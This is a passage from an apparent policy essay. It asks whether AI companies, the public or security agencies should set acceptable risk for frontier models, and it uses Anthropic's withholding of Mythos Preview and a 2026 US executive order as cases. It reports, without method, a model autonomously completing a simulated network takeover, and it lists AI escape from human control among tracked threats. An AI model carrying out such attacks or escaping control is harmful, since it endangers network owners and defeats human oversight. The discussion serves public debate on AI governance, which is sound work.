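Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describing the model as a step up over earlier ones. According to the institute's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But no earlier model had completed the simulation, and a real attacker who fails can often try again. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded one.

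The evidence supported caution, but Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy, which had no cyber threshold. This supports the argument from proximity, because staff working with the model noticed a danger that their written rules did not cover, and acted on it. But the policy would not have stopped them from releasing the model.

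### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic did not name the other organisations, and its announcement gave no scoring method and no way to appeal. At least four of the launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to invest. A neutral body would probably have picked those four too, since billions of people depend on their products, but it would have had no financial ties to explain.

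Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release, at least for a time. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure is based on the prices it charges. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

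By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was separately scanning open-source projects, and human reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious there. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Repairs were much slower. The volunteers and others who maintain the projects had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

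In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic chose it and made the estimates.

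A company that is the first to know of a danger has a duty to act, but knowing first does not give it the right to decide for everyone else. Suppose an engineer at a privately owned dam finds a crack. She should lower the water at once, without waiting for a permit. But if there are only 50 pumps for the towns downstream, her knowledge of the dam does not entitle her employer to choose which towns get them.

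Anthropic decided both to hold the model back and who would receive it. Holding it back needed nobody's permission, because a release would have put other people at risk. Choosing the recipients determined whose software would be repaired before rival companies had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. A small hospital supplier that was not on the list would face the same attackers with less time to prepare. A defender could answer that Anthropic owns the model and may share it with anyone. That is a good argument for most property, but it is weaker when people need the property to protect themselves from a danger its owner created.

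A short commentary in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, contains a blunter version of the objection, which is that a private company decided who got access with no government mandate, international oversight or national accountability.

### Governments without access

A week after the announcement, European governments knew little about the model. Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Yoshua Bengio told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Elly Rostoum wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, that the governor of the Bank of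 England had also pressed for access and had warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber-risk world open".

The European Union waited five months:

- In May, OpenAI was reported to be offering the European Commission access to its own new cyber model while Anthropic still had not, as LaCasse wrote in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.
- On May 28, Commission officials were due in San Francisco to ask for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).
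- By June 1, Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg for *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).
- On July 1, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, following a US export ban. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) carried the statement.
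- By September 10, ENISA had access to the successor model, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, thinks Anthropic acted rationally. In CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, she argues that Europe has legal authority over AI models but no trusted laboratory for testing sensitive ones. Britain's institute had tested Mythos by mid-April but had no legal power to block a release. Neither Europe nor Britain could have taken over Anthropic's decision that month, so those who favour company judgement because no public body could step in were right about the facts.

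The argument that companies should keep the job because no public body is capable of it no longer holds once such a body exists. Britain founded its institute in 2023 with £100 million in public money, and by April 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and months of hiring procedure had made it hard to recruit specialists. Governments can fix those problems. Anthropic suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term.

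Anthropic was not deciding entirely alone, either. By May the White House had told the company it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that the two sides were discussing new partners. Anthropic worked with the US government for several weeks before the June expansion, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the final list was the company's choice and how much was the government's.

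### Rules that arrive too early

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that it was probably too early for lawmakers to require particular if-then commitments, since many of the current tests might look badly designed within a year or two. The EU's AI Act, which became law that year, partly supports his view. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview there. The law could therefore miss a model that its developer thinks too dangerous to sell, while covering a chatbot that millions of people use. EU guidelines partly close this gap by counting internal use of a model as placing it on the market in some cases, such as when a service offered in the EU depends on the model.

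Companies also choose wording they later regret. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, as it stood in April, applied to a model that could "significantly help" certain expert teams. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already covered the model and many others, because they made experts more productive. It explained that it had meant a much larger effect, such as that of constant access to a world-leading specialist, and would probably revise the text. The narrower reading makes sense, because a threshold that every good research tool crosses is useless. But Anthropic settled on it after the model was finished, and the freedom to correct a bad definition quickly also lets a company weaken a threshold it finds inconvenient.

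Flexible thresholds can also drift across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum says a company can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, as Anthropic does with 2023, or with whatever tools are already available, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do. A fixed date could hold back careful companies while others go ahead, but a moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten releases raised the chance of a successful attack by 7 percent over the release before it, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would nearly double the chance. No company can prevent this by correcting its own thresholds, but a common rule could, even if it took years to write.

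### Asilomar and the gene-synthesis companies

Karnofsky never proposed that companies should keep this power permanently. He expected them to eventually put commercial opportunity ahead of their voluntary promises, and thought regulators should be stricter with companies than the companies would be with themselves. In his example timeline, company practices might be mature enough for formal standards and regulation after about two years, in late 2026. By then California required large developers to publish frameworks, and signatories to a voluntary EU code of practice had to write one and give it to the AI Office, but in both cases the companies still wrote the thresholds. In 2024 Karnofsky could also cite Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, but by 2026 the company no longer made that promise unconditionally.

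Biologists have twice written rules for their own field before governments did, with very different results. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments, and recommended that scientists not yet attempt the most dangerous ones.

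By June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health had turned these ideas into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the hazards proved smaller than many had feared. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Asilomar is the best precedent for the companies' case. The people closest to the work saw the danger first, paused it, and gave the government a draft that it could use within 16 months. Even so, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied the matter. The board let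 the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977.

Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem because a customer could try to buy parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check orders against a database of regulated pathogens and vet their customers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting the following spring. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new policy.

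The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. An attacker needs only one seller from the other 20 percent, and sellers who skip the checks save money. Members' checks can fail too. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The industry had given legislators a tested draft, but 15 years later American law still did not require every seller to screen.

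The main difference was what the government controlled. Most researchers at Asilomar depended on public grants, so one agency could turn their proposals into conditions of funding. DNA companies sell to private customers worldwide, and a funding rule reaches only some of them. AI companies are more like the DNA companies because they raise their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants to bind all of them will probably need a law.

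### Consent, procedure and results

The companies' position is weak on consent. Governments endorsed company frameworks at Seoul, which gave the companies some indirect consent, but that agreement did not cover who should receive a restricted model. Withholding Mythos Preview needed little consent, but releasing a model exposes people who never agreed to the risk, and Anthropic made its release decision itself too. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Later that month it released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

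Procedure was better, though uneven. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for a model that most readers could not use, and admitted there that its verdicts on catastrophic risk involved "judgment calls". Its policy also required it to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changes its risk assessment. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* objected that some partners had the model well before that discussion appeared on April 7, and the launch announcement confirms that many had been using it for several weeks. Whether Anthropic broke its own rule depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as deploying it publicly, and under the policy Anthropic's own officer settles such questions. The company also kept partners from sharing their findings freely at first, but Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid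 on Mythos* reports that it later let them tell other companies' security teams, regulators and the public.

The companies' strongest argument is their results. Thousands of serious flaws came to light before the model went on general sale, and it is hard to name a public body that could have arranged this by April 2026. But this depended on one company choosing to hold its model back, and Karnofsky warned that any given ability gets cheaper to build and brings in more developers. If five companies could each build such a model, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 percent.

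## The case that acceptable risk is a public decision

Anthropic could have released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. Critics can object to this arrangement without showing that Anthropic judged badly. They can accept that its staff understood the model best and still argue that the staff had no right to decide how much danger other people must live with.

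*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) bases this argument on the history of nuclear engineering. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West wrote it at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They write mainly about military AI, but their argument about who should decide applies to any AI system that could kill many people. They build on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped develop commercial reactors, and became a founder of modern risk analysis.

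### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Starr distinguished estimating a risk from deciding how much of it people should accept. A risk analyst works out what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what would make it less likely. Someone else has to make the decision, which depends on what people get in return for the risk and on what they value. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr and two colleagues argued in 1976 that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate, and they saw experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

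Suppose an engineer tells a town that the chlorine tanks at its waterworks have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a deadly leak, and that spending $5 million would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. Even if her figures are right, the town could spend the money on a school instead, and her knowledge of tanks gives her no special authority on that choice.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of both setting the limit on risk and arguing that their own systems meet it. In traditional safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit that has already been set. For example, engineers grade protective systems such as emergency shut-offs by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the lowest grade fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, and those at the highest fail between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. The level of risk that society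 tolerates determines which grade a plant needs, and the safety case then has to show that the equipment reaches it.

They object that Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to help produce the target itself. They also criticise companies for making safety claims about avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. SaferAI's low marks for risk tolerance support this criticism.

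The two researchers also dismiss many of the feared abilities of AI as speculative. That view has become harder to defend since Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. But their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on the danger being speculative, because the people exposed to it have more at stake if it is real.

### Starr's limits in deaths per year

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound for the risk from a nuclear plant of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people. He chose it to match the risks people normally accept in everyday life. His target for designers was 10,000 times stricter, at 10⁻⁸, which left room for errors in the estimates.

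Starr's abstract converts the design target of 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Khlaaf and West repeat the error in a footnote. The 10⁻⁸ figure is probably correct, because Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which is usually estimated at about one death per million people a year.

The table compares his limits with one that the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed in 1981 and one that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986. The last column shows what each limit would mean if it applied to all 340 million Americans.

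| Limit | Risk of death per person per year | Deaths per year if all Americans bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum | 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 |
| NRC, prompt death from an accident | about 5 in 10 million | about 170 |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | 3 or 4 |

The danger from a nuclear reactor falls mostly on the people who live near it, whereas an engineered pandemic could reach everyone. A limit that seems strict for a power plant's neighbours could therefore allow tens of thousands of deaths a year if a government applied it to AI.

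Starr's upper bound is also close to the risk of dying on American roads, where about 40,000 people die each year. But drivers choose to travel and benefit from it, while victims of a chemical attack get no benefit from the risk imposed on them. Starr himself had estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than those that others impose on them.

Starr drew that estimate from statistics on accidents and spending rather than from surveys. In *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on his work, Otway and Cohen (1975) noted that analysts can learn a society's preferences about risk from either source. An analyst who uses statistics must still decide which activities are comparable, and the public has no say in that. Starr is an awkward authority for the democratic case, since he thought society should decide but was willing to infer its decision from how people already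 lived.

### How the United States chose a nuclear limit

The NRC set its limit more openly. In May 1979, weeks after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, its expert advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. The committee also wanted Congress to give its views, according to *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a RAND study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

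Like Starr, the committee's trial proposal of October 1980 separated the technical work of estimating risks from the work of setting the criteria. An official NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), describes setting the criteria as a "predominantly social and political task".

Solomon and Nelson had good evidence that deciding how much risk is acceptable was not a technical job. They compared about 90 safety criteria that experts and organisations had proposed over ten years. Some differed by orders of magnitude, even though the reasons given for them were equally plausible.

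The NRC's advisers wanted to count one accident that killed many people as worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths. Solomon and Nelson opposed giving large accidents extra weight because they thought a full account of indirect harms already covered it. Better data on how often pumps fail would not have settled that disagreement.

The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public-interest groups. It published a draft policy in February 1982, revised it after public comments, began a trial of the revised version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. Khlaaf and West say such thresholds came from "broad democratic deliberations", which is only partly true here. Presidents appointed the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them, but Congress had left the agency to work out what "adequate protection" meant, and never voted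 on the number. This case is a better precedent for letting an accountable public agency decide after open debate than for letting voters decide.

The 1983 policy is also a limited precedent because its goals did not cover sabotage or the diversion of nuclear material. The commission saw no basis for measuring those risks and promised only to do everything necessary to keep them very low. Most of the AI threats that companies track involve someone deliberately misusing a model, which is much closer to sabotage than to equipment failure. A public body might therefore have to set its limits for AI misuse in words, such as a list of the kinds of help that no model may give, rather than in deaths per year.

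### What companies could still decide

Khlaaf and West object most strongly to companies setting risk tolerances on their own. Starr's approach left companies a large role. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research organisation, and wanted safety policy to rely heavily on the industry's self-interest. He argued that a company protecting its investment in a reactor would often be more careful than public safety required.

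Even so, according to the NRC history, he wanted the regulator to set standards for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites. He also wanted it to check that companies used good engineering and management, which was in their own financial interest.

Starr's reasoning supports less freedom for AI companies than for electricity companies. The accident at Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, the model is undamaged. Its owner might face lawsuits and lose customers, but it can keep selling access to the model the next day. Safeguards against misuse are therefore more like a containment building than a cooling pump, and by Starr's argument they need a public standard.

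A public standard can still begin as an industry proposal. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed keeping the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The commission's 1982 draft used the same figure for a large core melt, but its limits on the risk to individuals were stricter than the industry's. The commission was free to reject either number, so the industry advised on the standard but did not decide it.

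On this reading, a company may set a stricter limit than the public one, because that adds no risk for anyone else. It may also set a temporary limit where no public one exists, since otherwise there would be none. But it may not treat its own limit as the final decision on how much risk other people must bear. Even Karnofsky could accept most of this, because he expected regulation to follow the company frameworks.

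In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) call the company frameworks "a welcome and important first step" but say private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as test the models. They were particularly troubled by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in 2025 crossed the company's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond.

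Their own recommendations, written at the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight categories of risk. These include weapons and cyberattack, but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which the main company frameworks leave out. Involving more people could therefore change which harms count as well as the thresholds for them.

### When a company names an existential threat

The language of catastrophe can affect who gets to decide. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or anything else an audience values. If the audience agrees, it may accept emergency measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or detention without trial. If the audience does not agree, the theory calls the attempt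 only a securitising move.

Under the theory, a government could securitise a real epidemic or an invented plot. Wæver generally preferred to keep problems within ordinary politics, where opponents can ask for evidence and vote against a measure.

In 2021 the political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied the theory to AI, arguing that China's central government had presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Khlaaf and West say that in the United States, talk of an arms race and existential danger has similarly helped to justify putting AI into military systems under weaker safety standards. In both accounts, the claim of an emergency speeds up the use of AI.

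Unlike a government, a company that warns of a danger can't suspend a law or detain anyone, so it has to persuade officials or act only on its own products. But it may be the only one with direct evidence of the danger. If it says a model is too dangerous for outsiders to examine, they can't easily check the claim, and the secrecy gives the company more control over what happens next.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview partly fits this pattern, since the company warned of a grave danger and then chose who could use the model. But Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model, and the White House opposed one of Anthropic's plans to widen access.

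A company can therefore warn of an existential threat without taking the matter out of ordinary politics, as long as outsiders can test the claim and someone else can overrule the response. The warning is more worrying when the company asks for an exception with no end date, or says the evidence is too dangerous to show even to a public body.

### Whom experts and the public would choose

Few experts think that AI companies should set the thresholds alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Respondents rated statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Between 126 and 128 people rated each answer to the question of who should set thresholds:

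| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents rejected temporary sole control by companies almost as firmly as permanent control. This counts against the view that companies should decide until governments are ready. But the statement they rejected had companies acting "solely", while the Seoul commitments at least provide for advice from trusted outsiders. Respondents were not asked whether company thresholds are better than none.

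The experts didn't want to hand the decision to the general public either. They gave an average rating of 1.43 to the idea that academic and research institutions should provide input, 1.12 to input from AI companies and 0.66 to input from the public. They were neutral, at −0.02, on basing risk thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life, which is how Starr chose his upper bound.

The sample was not representative of the world's experts. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Among respondents who gave a location, 31 percent lived in the United States and another 30 percent in Britain or France. People who already favoured thresholds may have been more likely to answer, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are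 desirable. The average of −0.03 for governments and companies together could mean that most respondents had no view, or that supporters and opponents cancelled each other out.

In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government. The median was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Americans were divided about their own government, with 44 percent trusting it and 47 percent not. The question was about regulation in general, so the results don't show whom people would trust to decide how much pandemic risk is acceptable. But the 37 percent median for the United States does suggest a problem with it making a decision that the rest of the world would have to live with.

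### Proposals for a public decision

Some proposals would give public bodies more information, while others would let them set the limits. Sofi wants AI companies to submit their CBRN test results to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. He also wants formal, lasting channels between AI developers and bodies such as the OPCW. The rules would cover the whole industry, so a careful company would not be alone in submitting its results.

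The OPCW could probably judge a test about nerve agents better than most AI companies. But it has no mandate for biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate, so some of the most important results would need to go elsewhere. Member states would also have to require companies to report, much as they already do for chemical plants. Even then, a body that receives test results can tell the public that a company's estimate is wrong, but it cannot rule that the risk is too high unless someone gives it that power.

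Citizens' panels would address acceptable risk more directly. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, usually with quotas to match the population, and give them time to question experts before making recommendations. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. It recommended a change, and 66 percent of voters approved repeal in a 2018 referendum. In 2024 Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI, though not to set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

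Members of a panel on AI might hear that delaying a model's release by three months would allow better tests of how much it helps with pathogens, but would also postpone a tool that speeds up drug research. They could then say how large a reduction in risk would justify the delay. Their answer would depend partly on who chose the experts and wrote the options, so a panel organised by an AI company would still give that company influence over what risk is acceptable.

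On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The General Assembly had already created some of the necessary institutions in August 2025: a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a separate dialogue in which governments discuss policy. This arrangement resembles Starr's division between estimating and accepting risk, except that neither body can bind a company. A year is also very little time, given that the NRC needed seven years to agree on safety goals for one technology in one country.

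### Expertise, speed and the missing electorate

Some experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Starr's division partly addresses this concern, because a citizen does not need to understand virology to say how much pandemic risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Lay people have also handled harder technical questions than that, as the board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with recombinant DNA.

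Putting the public's answer into practice is harder. If a panel sets a risk threshold for AI-assisted attacks, experts must turn it into a capability threshold without knowing how many people would attempt an attack. Those experts could end up making the decision that the public thought it had made. Solomon and Nelson found that none of the 90 nuclear criteria dealt adequately with uncertain data, and there is much less evidence on deliberate attacks than on reactors.

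A public body can limit that discretion by requiring experts to publish the assumptions behind the conversion and show how the result changes under different ones. It can also decide which way to err when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that treats an uncertain result as crossing the threshold would not require an estimate of the number of attackers, but it would delay some harmless models. Whether that delay is acceptable again depends on what people value.

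A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk once and let an agency update the tests and capability thresholds, just as some statutes already leave technical details to regulators. Legislatures are slow, and Khlaaf and West concede that a society can take years or decades to settle its risk tolerance, but that tolerance doesn't have to change with every model. The NRC's goals have lasted 40 years while reactor designs and methods of analysis have changed. A legislature could also begin with a trial, as the NRC did in 1983. The companies' thresholds would still be needed in the meantime, because a dangerous model could arrive next month.

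A harder objection is that no electorate matches the population at risk. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, but a pandemic started with an American AI model could kill people anywhere. A worldwide vote is impractical, and a treaty body represents people only through their governments, some of which they did not choose. Children and future generations are also at risk but cannot vote.

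Countries will also disagree about how much risk to take. People in a poor country with few doctors might accept more danger in return for a capable medical model, while a rich country might prefer to wait. But neither can choose its own level of pandemic risk if the model is available worldwide. The most cautious country decides for everybody if any country can veto a release, while under majority rule the cautious minority is exposed to a danger it rejected.

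But the mismatch is even greater when a company decides. Its directors and shareholders are a far smaller group than any national electorate, and people abroad have no more say in its decision than in an American law. Governments can at least bargain with each other on their citizens' behalf, as the members of the OPCW did over novichoks.

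## The case for the security agencies

Governments already employ security officials to judge grave threats in secret and act on them quickly. Some policymakers want these officials to judge dangerous AI models too, because it is they who hold the intelligence, answer to elected leaders and can act on what they find. Supporters include the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank founded by veterans of Donald Trump's first administration.

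Intelligence would fill a gap in the companies' evidence. An uplift trial doesn't measure how many people will attempt an attack, but an agency that intercepts foreign communications may have a good idea. It may also know that a hostile state has already broken into a power company's network, and it can't always share this with an AI company or a citizens' panel without revealing how it found out.

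One argument for the security agencies is accountability, since they answer to a president whom voters can remove, and voters cannot remove the head of Anthropic. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President" to the soldier. That directive covers the security agencies' own use of AI, but the same reasoning applies to judging models built by others.

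Security officials also have powers that a testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The American government can restrict exports, prosecute hackers, order federal agencies to repair their networks and warn a utility in private.

This arrangement could fit Starr's division between estimating a risk and accepting it. Intelligence analysts would estimate the risk, and an elected president would decide whether to accept it. But Trump gave the most important decision to an appointed intelligence chief.

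### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced that it would hold back Mythos Preview. Much of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer networks. For example, it creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 is about judging new AI models:

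1. Officials build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The job falls to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. They had 60 days.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
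3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

This section imposes duties only on the agencies. A developer may decline to ask about its model or to share it. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system. That is true of models already on the market, which the NSA can test as any customer could. To test an unreleased model, the NSA needs the developer's cooperation or some other legal power.

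The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on October 1 could give it to the government on September 1. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so a company is free to ignore the process. If a company takes part and thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, the order gives it no way to appeal, and a clause near the end prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

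The order's test covers only cyberattack. It leaves out biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research, although company frameworks cover most of these. A general-purpose model that is very good at biology will usually be good at hacking too, so the NSA may catch many of the relevant models anyway. But it could miss a specialised one. For example, a future version of OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, could be dangerous in the hands of a virologist without being much use to a hacker.

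### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the government's new test was due. Fable 5, the version for general use, had been on sale for ten days at most. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

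US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company that sells to anyone with a credit card cannot easily check each customer's nationality, which probably explains why the export controls shut out everyone, including Americans.

The shutdown was temporary. By September Anthropic was offering a newer Fable to the public, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5. But the government had not published the standard the models had failed in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns American developers that officials can suspend their main products at short notice, "under criteria the public has never seen".

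Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" on social media. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

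The delay lasted only 12 days and did OpenAI little lasting harm. If GPT-5.6 could find software flaws as well as Mythos Preview had, even a short head start would have helped the people who maintain computer systems at banks and hospitals. The government acted much faster than the treaty members, who took 20 months to add novichoks to the treaty's list. But the benchmark was not due until August 1, so neither decision shows how well the system in the order works. Officials were improvising, and the public has no evidence of how dangerous they found either model.

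### The framework finished in August

The administration also had until August 1 to write the voluntary framework, which sets out the detailed rules for steps such as sharing a model. A White House official told Axios that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the finished version with invited companies. Axios learned that there was no plan to publish it.

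People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, which means that the developer keeps control of it and does not let others download it. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term.
- During the 30-day review, only some government employees can use the model. It stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who has access.
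- Various administration officials take part in the review, so no single office runs it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts an open model, one that anyone can download, after its release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the tests more realistic, since late training and safeguards can change what a model will do, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem. A developer that learns just before release that its model can hack into power stations has a strong commercial reason to dispute the finding.

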